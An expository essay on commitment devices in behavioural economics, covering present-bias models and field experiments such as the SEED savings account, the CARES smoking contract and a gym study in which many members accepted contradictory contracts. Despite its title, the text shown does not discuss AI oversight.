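# Commitment devices: how many people want them, how often they hold, how people escape them, and what this predicts for AI oversight

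## What a commitment device is and why a person might want one

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes now to restrict their later choices, or to make some of them less attractive, because they expect to choose badly otherwise. Examples include cutting up a credit card, taking a fixed sum of cash to a party, and renting a motel room for the day to get some writing done. Such behaviour puzzles economists because, on the standard account of choice, an extra option can never make a person worse off, since they can ignore it.

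In *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the theory and evidence, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) could not define a commitment device in one line, because the same arrangement can count or not depending on the person's motive. They require that the arrangement mainly help a person carry out a plan that the person's own later conduct puts at risk, and that it have no strategic purpose towards anyone else. An opera season pass counts if the buyer wants to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she wants to keep her husband from a football game. A long gym membership may well be a commitment device, but people probably buy toilet paper in bulk just to save trips to the shop. The second condition also excludes a general who burns the bridge behind her own army to show the enemy that her soldiers cannot retreat. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, exclude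 this case for the same reason.

The idea of a commitment device is much older than the economic theory. Homer has Odysseus tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Robert Strotz gave the first formal theory in 1956 and used himself as an example: he took his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, even though this lost him interest he could have used. In essays from the late 1970s onwards, Thomas Schelling collected the everyday tricks by which people manage themselves, and the social theorist Jon Elster made Homer's story the emblem of the subject in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson took a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 for the relation between generations and applied it to one person's saving. He argued that houses, pensions and other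 assets that are hard to sell work as commitments, because their owners cannot easily spend them on impulse. Two years later, in *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences" and compared people who foresee their own lapses with people who do not.

### Savings accounts, contracts and pay-rise plans

Three arrangements appear repeatedly in the evidence. The first is a commitment savings account, which blocks withdrawals until a date or amount the saver has chosen, or penalises missed deposits. The best-known example is the SEED account, which Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed with a small rural bank in the Philippines and described in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). Each client picked either a month, such as the one before school fees fell due, or a target sum, such as the price of a new roof. Clients could not withdraw the money or change the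 goal until they reached it. The contract made exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so clients got nothing for giving up access except the restriction itself.

SEED clients promised not to withdraw their savings until they reached a target sum or a set date, but they did not have to make another deposit after the first. Ashraf and colleagues suspected that the target sum was the stronger goal, because a client who stopped depositing could not get at the money already in the account, whereas a client with a date had only to wait. Of the 202 people who opened accounts, 140 chose a date.

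In a commitment contract, a person agrees to forfeit money, or something else of value, if they miss a goal they have set themselves. Bryan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any commitment that takes the form of an agreement between two parties. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a test of one such contract, the CARES programme, on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. The website stickK.com, which the economists Ian Ayres and Dean Karlan founded with Jordan Goldberg, a Yale business student, offers contracts of this sort.

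Save More Tomorrow, a plan by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, is much less demanding. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement savings, and they can leave at any time. Ashraf and colleagues call this a non-binding commitment. When the rise arrives, employees save more unless they take the trouble to opt out.

Bryan and colleagues place commitments on a scale from hard to soft, according to the consequences of going back on the plan. Hard commitments carry a material penalty or reward, as with an account that forfeits its interest when the saver misses a monthly instalment, and the hardest remove a choice altogether. Soft commitments have only psychological consequences, as with a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" that has no rules attached. On this scale CARES and the SEED account's block on withdrawals are hard, and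 Save More Tomorrow is soft. A single product can contain both kinds. Most SEED clients also paid a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break, and Ashraf and colleagues judged the barrier largely psychological. Soft commitments seem to be more common in practice, but Bryan and colleagues found very little satisfactory theory about why they should work. The model that follows applies mostly to hard commitments.

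### Present bias

Ordinary impatience does not give people a reason to bind themselves. Economists usually describe it as exponential discounting, in which a person values a reward less by the same proportion for each day they have to wait. Someone who discounts this way may care little about next year, but their preference between rewards on two future dates will not change merely because the nearer date has arrived.

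Most people do seem to change their minds in this way. O'Donoghue and Rabin suppose that people are offered a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, they suggest, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1 most people would be inclined to put the task off. A high rate of ordinary impatience can't explain this, as they show with a calculation in *Present Bias* (2015). Someone who discounts exponentially and cares 1 percent less about tomorrow than about today would care some forty times more about today than about the same day next year, since 0.99 to the power of 365 is about 0.026. Nobody does, so people must be giving extra weight to the present itself.

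The present-bias model adds exactly that:

U = u(now) + β × (sum of later u)

Here u is the pleasure or pain of a single period, and U is how good a whole course of action looks at the moment of choosing. The person counts the present in full and multiplies everything later by β, a number below 1. The full version also includes a second factor, δ, for ordinary impatience, but over days or weeks it is close enough to 1 to leave out. The model concerns pleasures and pains as a person feels them. It does not apply directly to payments, because someone with savings or credit can spend money before or after it arrives.

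A small example, adapted from lecture slides by Laibson (2022), in *Intertemporal Choice Introduction*, contains most of what the theory has to say. A task, say a session of exercise, costs 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 later. Let β be 0.6, the value Laibson used to draw his curve in 1997 (he has since taken 0.7 as typical of the estimates). Seen in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β shrinks both of them:

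0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2

The task looks worth doing, and the person plans to do it. On the day the cost has moved into the present, where it counts in full, while the benefit is still to come:

0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2

Now it looks like a loss, so the person skips it. The task and the person's β are the same in both calculations. If nothing intervenes, the same thing can happen the next day, and the person may go on for a long time planning to exercise tomorrow.

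According to Ericson and Laibson, the reversal happens only when the cost is less than the benefit but more than β times the benefit. In the example, the cost is 6, which is between 4.8 and 8. If the task had cost 4, the person would have done it on the day despite the bias, and if it had cost 9, they would never have planned to do it.

Whether a person wants a commitment device depends on how present-biased they expect to be. Believed present bias, written β̂, is the value of β that a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated person knows their bias exactly, so β̂ = β. A naive person expects to have none, so β̂ = 1. A partly naive person knows they are biased but underestimates how much, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

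In the example, the sophisticated person foresees the −1.2 and knows that without a commitment the task will not get done, so its value is zero. With a commitment that works, the task is worth 1.2 in advance, so this person would give up anything worth less than 1.2 today to be held to the plan. The naive person has the same preferences and will also skip the task, but expects to do it and so sees no reason to give up anything for a commitment. Laibson's slides predict that naive people will join a gym and never go, while sophisticated people will not join, though they might look for some way to commit themselves.

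A partially naive person may or may not want a device. With β̂ = 0.8, the person expects the task to look worth 0.8 × 8 − 6 = 0.4 on the day, so they expect to do it and want no device. With β̂ = 0.7, the expected value is −0.4, so the person foresees the lapse and wants a device. But they expect the pull against the plan to be only a third of its real strength, and may choose a penalty too small to prevent the lapse.

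### Who gains from a pure restriction

In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), Laibson calls a commitment "pure" if it restricts choice and does nothing else for the person. For someone with β = 1, the 6-and-8 task is worth 2 both in advance and on the day. They will do it anyway, so a device that forces them to do it has no benefit. If there is any uncertainty, the device makes them worse off, because they may wake up with a twisted ankle and want to stay at home. Bryan and colleagues make the same point about a runner who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile run. If her present and later wishes don't conflict, she might at best be indifferent to the contract, and given a small chance of surprises she would refuse it. A pure commitment is also no use to a present-biased person whose bias doesn't change the decision, as with the task that costs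 4.

In the temptation models that began with the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, however, resisting an option takes effort even when the person succeeds. A diner who means to order fish, and will order it, may still prefer a menu without steak. Such a person would pay for a commitment that doesn't change what they do, which the present-bias model rules out.

People also restrict themselves for reasons other than self-control. A locked account keeps money from a spouse, or from relatives and neighbours who might ask for it, and Bryan and colleagues report strong evidence from developing countries that people want commitments for this reason. An illiquid investment often pays a better return, which would attract even an investor who doesn't value the lock. Other apparent commitments may be mistakes. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a shopper who keeps buying small packets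 of snacks could be rationing herself, or could be wrongly predicting each time that she won't want many. Signing a commitment form is therefore weak evidence of present bias unless the researcher can rule out these other explanations.

It is weaker evidence still that the person will be better off. Economists who use the present-bias model usually treat the judgement made in advance as the correct one, so they count skipping the task as an error. Bryan and colleagues are uneasy about this. The runner halfway round her course knows more about how much her legs hurt than she did when she signed, and people forget pain, so her earlier judgement may have been the wrong one. We can't tell which judgement was better from her choices alone. If the task turns out to cost 9 rather than 6, skipping it is the right decision and a commitment that prevents it does harm. A commitment also does harm if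 the person breaches it anyway and loses both the stake and the benefit.

### Take-up, follow-through and the effect of an offer

Trials of commitment devices report several numbers that are easy to confuse. Take-up is the share of people offered a commitment who accept it. Among those who accept, follow-through is the share who do what the commitment requires. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered a commitment. To measure it, researchers choose at random who gets the offer and compare everyone in that group, including those who refused, with everyone in a group that got no offer. Comparing people who accepted with people who refused would be misleading because, for example, people who sign up to stop smoking are probably keener to stop in the first place.

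CARES shows how much these numbers can differ. Take-up was 11 percent. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that 66 percent of signers failed to quit, so follow-through was about 34 percent. The intention-to-treat effect was 3 percentage points. Out of every hundred smokers offered the contract, eleven signed and roughly four of those quit. If the offer made no difference to the eighty-nine who declined, about three of the four quit because of the contract and the other would have quit anyway. On that assumption, the contract raised signers' chance of quitting by some 27 points (3 divided by 11). Supporters can fairly cite that gain, but it is also fair to object that nine in ten smokers did not want the contract and that most who signed lost their money.

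Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Some think people want to bind themselves and benefit when offered a good way to do it. Others think that demand is small and largely disappears once a commitment costs anything, and that many people who sign up misjudge themselves and end up worse off. A third group would rely less on individual foresight and have employers, lenders or the law set the commitment.

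## The case that people want to bind themselves and gain from it

The best evidence that people want to bind themselves, and do better when they can, comes from four field experiments, two in the Philippines and two in India. In each, researchers offered people a restriction that should have appealed little to anyone without a self-control problem. Some people accepted, and on average the offer changed behaviour in the direction the researchers predicted. The detailed results varied more, and two of the experiments included many failures.

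### The SEED savings account

In 2003 Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided 4,001 clients of the Green Bank of Caraga into three groups. Half would be offered the locked account, called SEED. A quarter would get a visit from marketers who helped them set a savings goal and urged them to save more in their existing accounts. The remaining quarter would get neither. Interviewers found and surveyed 1,777 of these clients, and the results cover only them. The bank's marketers then offered SEED to 710 people, and 202 of them (28.4 percent) opened an account.

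A year later, average savings in the offer group had grown by 411 pesos more than in the group that heard nothing. This figure covers all of a client's accounts at the bank, so it doesn't count money moved between those accounts. Clients had held about 500 pesos on average before the trial, so the gain was 81 percent. That was worth about $8, in a district where a doctor's visit cost around $3 and a month's rice for a family of five cost $20. Most people in the offer group never opened the account they were offered. If the offer had no effect on them, the average gain among those who did open one was about 1,700 pesos.

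The 81 percent estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest conventional threshold. Compared with clients who got only the marketing visit, the gain shrinks to 288 pesos, which Ashraf and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Because a few big savers can swing an average, they also counted how many clients had increased their savings at all, and this result is firmer. Clients in the offer group were about 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings than clients who heard nothing, and between 5 and 6 points more likely than clients who got only the visit. So the account probably added something to the encouragement.

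Who opened the accounts bears on the argument about self-knowledge. Before the trial, interviewers asked each client to choose between 200 pesos today and 300 in a month, and some minutes later between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 percent were more impatient in the first choice than in the second, as present bias predicts. Women who showed this pattern were 16 percentage points more likely to open a SEED account than other women, though again only at the 10 percent level of significance. Among men the difference was under 5 points and could easily be chance. Another 20 percent of clients reversed in the opposite direction, and this did not predict whether they opened an account. Ashraf and colleagues take this as a sign that the result for women is more than survey noise. They suggest that women in this region usually manage the household's money and so have had more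 chances to notice the problem.

After a year, half the accounts still held only the opening minimum of 100 pesos. Six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount had reached it. All six rolled their money over into a new SEED account, though some now had enough to earn more interest in a time deposit, so they presumably valued the lock. Clients also left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts whose target date had passed, but many of those accounts probably held only 100 pesos, which makes this weaker evidence that clients valued the lock.

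The contract barred only withdrawals, so clients who stopped depositing did not breach it, and nobody used its exceptions in the first six months. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some clients were partly naive. They saw that a locked account would help them but did not foresee that they would stop paying into it. The bank offered automatic transfers, which would have dealt with this, but only two of the 202 clients signed up. Many said they didn't use their ordinary accounts often enough for a transfer to be worthwhile.

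The gain also faded. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's 32-month follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), found that the offer group's advantage had fallen to 164 pesos, or 33 percent, and was no longer statistically significant. Only 26 of the 202 clients had spent the money on the goal they originally named. The follow-up also reports that about a quarter of clients ever made a second deposit, while the published article reports about half.

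It is unclear why the effect faded. The bank did nothing to promote SEED after the first year, and even clients who had used the account heavily did not start again with a new goal, so perhaps people need somebody to prompt them each time. Families may also have pushed back. One woman who missed her goal said that her husband had wanted the money within reach. People may also have signed up because they trusted the bank, saved more than was good for them and then stopped. Ashraf and colleagues doubt this, because clients in the offer group were more likely a year later to say that they regretted spending and wished they had saved. People who had saved too much should have said the reverse. But it is odd to count this regret as a benefit. Most people in the group had refused the account or hardly used it, and the offer may mainly have reminded them of the saving they weren't doing.

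SEED is also an impure test of self-control, because a locked account keeps money from other people as well as from its owner. *Female Empowerment* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2010) found that married women who were offered the account gained more say in household decisions, while men did not. The gain was largest for women who had started with the least say, and their households later bought more goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. The offer may well have left these women better off, but some may have wanted to protect money from their husbands rather than from themselves. Single women opened accounts at least as often as married women, which suggests that protection from husbands was not the only motive, although most single women in the Philippines live with relatives who might also ask for money.

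### The CARES smoking contract

CARES is closer to a clean test of whether people want to bind themselves, because someone who only wanted to hide money from relatives would have little reason to choose a locked account that forfeits everything if they smoke. The test isn't perfectly clean, since one successful client told interviewers that he had signed up to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. Bank staff approached people in the street, asked whether they smoked regularly and recruited 2,000 who did. All received a pamphlet on the dangers of smoking and some tips on quitting. Giné and colleagues had the staff offer the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Another 603 got a pocket-sized picture of, for example, a blackened lung, and 616 got only the pamphlet.

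Eighty-three smokers signed. A bank employee visited most of them each week to collect deposits, and this service seems to have been a large part of the appeal, since about 12 percent of smokers signed when the offer included it and about 4 percent when it didn't. The visits saved clients a trip to the bank, but they may also have put some social pressure on clients, who would not want the collector to smell cigarettes on them. So we can't tell from CARES how much of its effect came from the money at risk. By the sixth month the average client had deposited about 550 pesos, or $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

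At six months, smokers in the offer group were between 3.3 and 5.8 percentage points more likely to pass the urine test than those who got only the pamphlet. But the bank arranged the test date up to four weeks ahead, so a smoker could pass by staying off cigarettes for a few days. Giné and colleagues therefore put more weight on a second test at twelve months, which came with only a day or two of warning. By then the bank had returned or given away all the deposits, so no money depended on the result. The offer group was still 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass. The range depends on how one counts the many people whom the staff couldn't find or who refused the test. The lowest figure treats all of them as smokers. On that basis, about 9 percent of people without the offer had quit, so the offer raised the quit rate by more than a third. Almost everyone took the picture cards when offered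 them, but the cards had no detectable effect.

Of the 83 smokers who signed, 29 passed the six-month test and 54 (65 percent) failed. The paper reports 66 percent, which appears to include two smokers from the picture-card group who heard about the contract and asked for it. At the surprise test a year after signing, 14 of the 29 passed again, and 7 of the 54 who had failed now passed. So 21 of the 83 signers, or 25 percent, had nicotine-free urine after a year.

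These counts do not fit easily with the headline effect. A gain of 3.4 points across 781 people would be about 27 additional quitters, but only 21 signers passed, and a few of them would surely have quit anyway. Hearing about the contract may have encouraged some people who turned it down, a possibility Giné and colleagues mention. Or chance may have inflated the estimate, whose margin of error is wide enough to allow for it. If the signers would otherwise have quit at the same 9 percent rate as everyone else, the contract produced about 14 quitters, or 1.8 per hundred people offered it. Since people who sign are probably keener to quit than average, even 14 may be too many. An effect of 1.8 points is still respectable for an addiction treatment, but it is about half the figure usually reported.

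### Contracts that could only lower a worker's pay

Workers in the third experiment could make a similar choice repeatedly and learn from the results, whereas the CARES signers decided once, for six months. J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India* describes a study of 102 employees at a data-entry firm that normally paid a fixed rate for each item entered. For about a year, researchers also let the workers choose a contract with a daily target. It paid the normal rate if they reached the target and half that rate if they fell short.

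Economists call a contract like this "dominated", since it can pay less than the ordinary contract for the same work but can never pay more. Someone who cares only about pay and effort, and who trusts herself to work as hard as she intends, has no reason to pick it. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, found that workers did pick it and that their output went up. An earlier version from 2013 gives the sizes: workers chose the dominated contract 36 percent of the time, and using it raised output by as much as an 18 percent increase in the piece rate would have done. The 36 percent counts occasions rather than people, so it isn't directly comparable with the take-up of SEED or CARES. (The journal also printed a two-page erratum in 2022, which anyone relying on the article's exact figures should consult.)

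Workers' effort around paydays was a second sign of self-control problems. The researchers had assigned paydays at random, and workers put in more effort as their own approached. Ordinary impatience would hardly produce this over a few days, but people who overweight the present would work less when payment was a week off and more when it was close. According to Kaur and colleagues, the workers whose effort rose most before payday also tended to respond most to the dominated contracts, and this link grew stronger with experience. That would make sense if workers were gradually learning how much help they needed. It is harder to explain if they chose the contracts out of confusion, which ought to wear off over a year of daily practice.

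A worker who missed her target lost only half a day's pay and could go back to the ordinary contract, whereas a smoker who lapsed in the last week lost everything he had deposited over six months.

### Paying to be held to sobriety in Chennai

In the fourth experiment, reported in *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Frank Schilbach studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, over three weeks. The drivers came to a study office each day and took a breath test. Some received a flat payment for coming, while others received more if they arrived sober and less if they had been drinking. Schilbach also let drivers choose between the two schemes. Most chose the sobriety scheme when it paid a sober driver more than the flat payment. About a third still chose it when the flat payment was higher than anything the sobriety scheme could pay, which meant giving up money even if they arrived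 sober.

Drivers whom Schilbach randomly assigned to the sobriety payments drank less during the day. Their savings rose by about 50 percent, although he found no clear change in how much they worked or earned. Their total drinking did not fall, which suggests that they put off drinking until after the test. This complied with the scheme, which paid only for arriving sober, but a driver who hoped the payments would make him drink less overall would have been disappointed. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the change would have lasted.

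The Chennai result comes closest to showing how much money people will give up for commitment. About a third of the drivers turned down money they could have had just for showing up. SEED clients gave up only access to their savings, which is a small sacrifice for someone who wasn't going to need the money.

### From a costly choice to self-knowledge

Supporters read choices like these as evidence that people understand their own weaknesses. The reasoning follows from the model of present bias. Take the task that costs 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 later, for a person with β = 0.6, and suppose that it is a day's extra typing. She can sign a contract that takes 3 from her later pay if the work isn't done. The penalty is large enough to work: on the day, doing the task feels like a loss of 1.2, but skipping it now feels like a loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Suppose also that on one day in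 ten the computer breaks down, so that she can't do the work but must pay the penalty regardless. Seen in advance, the contract is worth

0.6 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3) = 0.9

What she compares this with depends on what she believes about herself. If she knows that she will skip the task without a contract, the alternative is worth nothing and she should sign. If she is naive and expects to do the work anyway, the alternative looks like

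0.6 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.08

and she should refuse. To her the contract is only a chance of losing money on a day when the computer fails. Both women have the same β and face the same contract, so a signature tells us what the signer expects of herself. It tells us more when signing costs more, since a free offer might tempt even a naive person who sees no harm in it.

Critics reply that some people sign by mistake or because somebody persuaded them to, in which case signing would not be evidence of self-knowledge. The best defence is that people who sign also tend to show other signs of a self-control problem. In SEED, the women who reversed their choices in the survey were the most likely to accept. In CARES, 66 percent of signers already tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke, compared with 51 percent of those who declined the contract, though this difference shrinks once Giné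 and colleagues control for the smokers' other characteristics. People with such habits presumably know that they are easily tempted. Among the data-entry workers, take-up went together with the payday pattern, and they had a year to learn from experience. None of these correlations is decisive on its own, and the SEED one is statistically weak, but random error would not have produced them all.

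Even if the argument is sound, signing a costly contract implies only that a person expects some lapse, so that β̂ is below 1, and not that she has judged her bias correctly. In the CARES survey before the offer, 74 percent of the people who later signed said that they would actually quit within six months, but 35 percent passed the test. On the simple model, people who expect to quit unaided should have refused to put money at risk. Perhaps many of them were only voicing a hope, or perhaps they thought they would probably quit and wanted insurance in case they didn't. Either way, their predictions were much too optimistic. Giné and colleagues think that partly sophisticated smokers account for the effect.

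### Whether an average gain justifies an offer that many fail

The case for CARES doesn't depend on most signers succeeding. People who didn't like the contract could refuse it at no cost, and nearly nine in ten did. Doctors offer smokers nicotine patches and gum although most people who try them go on smoking, and Giné and colleagues argue that CARES compares well with those treatments both in the share of smokers who accept and in its effect on those who do. (The authors had an interest in the idea. When the article appeared, Karlan was president of stickK.com and Zinman sat on its research advisory board, as the article discloses.)

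They also point out that those who failed had not risked much. Clients who failed had an average of 277 pesos in the account, about $5.50, while those who passed had 1,080. Nearly nine in ten of those who failed had missed enough deposits in a row to lose the collection service, so most had stopped adding to the stake well before the test. The forfeits totaled roughly 15,500 pesos, or $310, and went to charity. Even if the contract produced only 14 quitters, the forfeits come to about $22 per quitter. Giné and colleagues put the scheme's cost at about $700 per quitter, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. With 14 quitters it would be nearer $1,300. That is still well below the $3,400 a year that, by an official estimate, American employers gain from each worker who stops smoking, not counting any benefit to the worker's health. Comparing Philippine costs with American benefits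 is rough, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a lot of error.

A contract can also help smokers who fail it. Several clients who failed said that they had at least spent less on cigarettes. Public-health researchers have also found that a failed attempt makes a later success more likely, so a smoker might reasonably use the contract to make one serious attempt among several. CARES offers little support for this. Of the 54 clients who failed at six months, 7 (13 percent) had quit by twelve months, not far above the 9 percent among smokers who got no offer.

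Against this, an average can rise while many people lose. In CARES, perhaps 14 people gained, while the 54 who failed forfeited their money, most of them for nothing in return. The headline figure leaves out these losses because the researchers measured smoking, not what people paid. A loss of $5.50 was about a tenth of a month's income for these smokers. In SEED, the group offered the account was ahead of the group that heard nothing by 411 pesos on average after a year, but by only 62 pesos at the median. Ashraf and colleagues also decline to claim that saving more made people better off. Some families may have needed the cash for something the contract's exceptions did not cover, and a larger bank balance would not show that.

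Neither side can settle this by totaling the gains and losses in pesos, since the winners do not compensate the losers. A better question is whether the people who lost would have accepted the gamble if they had known the odds. On the CARES numbers, a well-informed smoker would have been trading an expected loss of about 180 pesos (65 percent of 277) for an increase in the chance of being smoke-free after a year from 9 percent to 25 percent. Many smokers who want to quit would take that gamble, and would see failing the test as bad luck they had known was possible. But the signers seem to have misjudged the odds, since three in four had told the bank's staff that they would quit. If they had known that two in three would fail, some might have kept their money, and others might have signed anyway and deposited more. Giné and colleagues mention that banks could tell people the failure rate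 when marketing such contracts. This would cost almost nothing to try, and it would help separate the smokers who wanted a gamble from those who thought they were sure to quit.

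## The case that demand for commitment is small and often mistaken

Few firms sell people restrictions on their own behaviour, although they should be able to make money doing so if people know that they will give in to temptation. Laibson pointed out in 2015 that experimenters could get some people, usually a minority, to bind themselves, but that very few pure commitments had reached the market without help from behavioural economists or their students. StickK.com had such help. Laibson's 2018 lecture slides add only a few more examples, such as software that blocks websites and Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up and chase it. The slides also list, with a question mark, buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon.

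Sales are an imperfect measure of demand for commitment. People can delete a distracting app for free, so nobody sells that service, and someone with a mortgage and a pension may already have all the commitment she wants. But these reasons probably can't explain why the market is so small. Laibson's explanation is that the theory never implied much demand.

### Why a person who knows her bias might refuse a free deadline

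Laibson's model concerns a person with one task that takes about an hour. Each day she learns how much the effort would cost her, which depends on how busy she is, and either does the task or waits. The effort costs $20 on average, a typical hourly wage, and each day of waiting costs another $5. An American household earning $61,000 loses about that much each day it puts off joining a pension plan in which the employer adds 50 cents to every dollar saved, up to 6 percent of pay. The person's β is 0.7, and she knows it. Before the task begins, she can set a free deadline that makes her do it on the first day, whatever the effort costs. The deadline can't make exceptions for busy days because nobody else can check how busy she is.

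Suppose that the cost of the task on any day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. With the deadline, she pays $20 on average. Without it, Laibson's equations imply that she pays about $16, so she turns the deadline down. If she waits a day, she expects to lose $5 and then pay the same $16 on average, for a total of $21. Present bias shrinks this to 0.7 × $21 = $14.70, so she does the task on the first day when it costs less than $14.70. On average, she spends about $7.30 on effort and loses $8.60 through delay. Someone with no present bias would do the task on the first day when it cost less than $20, and would pay $15 on average. Her procrastination therefore costs her about $1, while the deadline would leave her about $4 worse off.

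With a free deadline, the general condition for wanting one is

highest cost ÷ (2 − β) < average cost + daily loss < highest cost ÷ β

When the highest cost is $40, she wants the deadline only if the daily loss is between about $11 and $37. If the loss is smaller, she does better by keeping the freedom to wait for a quiet day, and if it is larger, she will do the task at once anyway. If the cost were less uncertain, ranging only from $10 to $30, she would want the deadline whenever the daily loss was between $3 and $23, which includes Laibson's $5.

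Partial naivety reduces demand further, because the person decides based on the present bias she believes she has, β̂, rather than her actual present bias, β. Laibson sets β̂ at 0.85. With costs between $0 and $40, a person with this belief wants a deadline only if the daily loss is between about $15 and $27, a range less than half as wide as before. For a fully naive person, the range disappears.

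Charging for commitment reduces demand even more. Laibson supposes that a commitment costs $5, including any fee and the trouble of setting it up. If the cost of the task varies between $0 and $40, a deadline is worth at most about $2, whatever the daily loss from delay, even to someone who knows her bias exactly, so she won't pay for one. Demand survives for tasks whose cost is fairly predictable and whose delay does little harm each day, because people can put these off longest. It also survives if the cost can vary by more than $160 either side of the average, which is hard to imagine for an hour's chore. For a partly naive person, a price of $3.53 is enough to remove demand even for the predictable tasks. She expects a task that always costs $20 to cost her at most $20 ÷ 0.85 = $23.53 once she allows for delay, so she will pay no more than the $3.53 difference to commit.

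Laibson called commitment a "hothouse flower" that grows only under special conditions, though he left open whether people value it highly in other settings. The calculation shows that present bias alone is no reason to expect much demand, and that a person who refuses a commitment may understand herself perfectly well. But it covers a mild problem, a single chore with a loss of $5 a day. A smoker has to make an effort every day and may lose years of life, so the calculation doesn't show that smokers should refuse a contract like CARES.

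### Take-up when somebody makes the offer

Experiments have found more demand for commitment than this model predicts. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, collected 31 studies and reported that on average 35 percent of people accepted penalties and 46 percent accepted a restriction on their choices. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a study of loan repayment, cites the published version of the same work for a much lower figure, an average take-up of 22 percent across 14 penalty studies.

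That citation mistakenly combines two figures. The published version, *Who chooses commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021), lists 14 penalty studies, but their average is 37 percent. The 22 percent is the average for the five studies in which people risked their own money. The average was 47 percent in the six studies where people risked "house money" that the researchers had given them, and 42 percent in the three that used other stakes, such as course grades. For contracts that remove options altogether, the published average is 45 percent.

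Of these figures, 22 percent is the best guide to how many people will risk their own money on a goal, but it comes from only five studies, with results ranging from 11 percent (CARES) to 36 percent (the Indian data-entry workers). The gap between 22 and 47 percent may not be entirely due to whose money was at stake, because the studies also differed in other ways, including the people, the goals and the size of the penalties.

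These averages also come from commitments offered for free, and demand can fall sharply once there is a price. Carrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which 59 percent of people accepted a free restriction on how they could later schedule some work, but substantially fewer accepted it at a small price. Only 33 percent had shown present bias in the work they chose, so many who took the free offer had shown no sign of needing it. The main exception is the rickshaw drivers in Chennai, about a third of whom gave up money to make their pay depend on being sober.

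Two other experiments in the table measured what people would pay for a restriction. In a 2020 working paper by Ek and Samahita, 27 percent would pay something. In a study by Milkman and colleagues, 61 percent would pay to have their access to tempting audiobooks limited to the gym. Carrera and colleagues warn that such figures can be too high. If a survey doesn't allow negative prices, people who mistakenly overvalue the restriction add to the measured demand, while those who undervalue it are recorded as zeros. *Too much commitment?* (Ek and Samahita, 2023) considers the possibility that people pay for commitments they turn out not to need.

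Demand also depends on when the offer comes. Dykstra (2024), in *Patience Across Payday*, gave 1,229 American online workers a 1 percent chance of winning $50. They could choose to receive the money on a payday at least a month ahead or three weeks after that payday, when they might be short of cash. Overall, 34 percent chose the later date. Those who decided eight days before their own payday were 11.8 percentage points more likely to choose it than those who decided the day after payday. They were also the most likely to say that they were low on cash. Dykstra's interpretation, which may be right, is that being short of money reminded them of a real problem. But the day they answered did not change how much they would need the money in the later month, so at least some people must have misjudged that need on one day or the other.

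### A gym that offered contracts in both directions

The most direct evidence that people accept commitments by mistake comes from the gym experiment that Carrera and colleagues ran in a Midwestern American city in 2015 and 2016. The 1,248 participants, members of a fitness centre attached to a university, completed an online survey. The researchers then used the gym's card readers to track their visits for four weeks.

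In the survey, members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they came to the gym at least 12 times in the four weeks. The conditional payment could never be worth more than the unconditional one, so it was a pure commitment. Two of the three groups of recruits also considered targets of 8 and 16 visits. The researchers then offered the reverse choice, between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if the member made fewer visits than the same target.

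| Target | Accepted a contract to reach it | Accepted a contract to stay below it | Accepted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | about 30% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | about 21% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | about 14% |

A person might have a good reason to accept either contract on its own. Most people who want to bind themselves presumably want to exercise more, and a few may think they spend too much time at the gym. But nobody can sensibly want to be fined both for coming fewer than 12 times and for coming 12 times or more. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted the contract to exercise less at the same target. People who accepted one were more likely to accept the other. At the 12-visit target, 21 percent of members accepted both, compared with about 15 percent if the two choices had been unrelated.

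Carrera and colleagues think that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth, or liked saying yes to an offer. Mistakes of this kind raise take-up overall when the choice is yes or no and few people have a good reason to say yes. Suppose 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly. Then 0.5 percent of people turn down a contract they want and 9.5 percent accept one they don't, so take-up is 14 percent, nearly three times the true demand. People especially prone to error will tend to accept both contracts, which would explain why the two choices were correlated.

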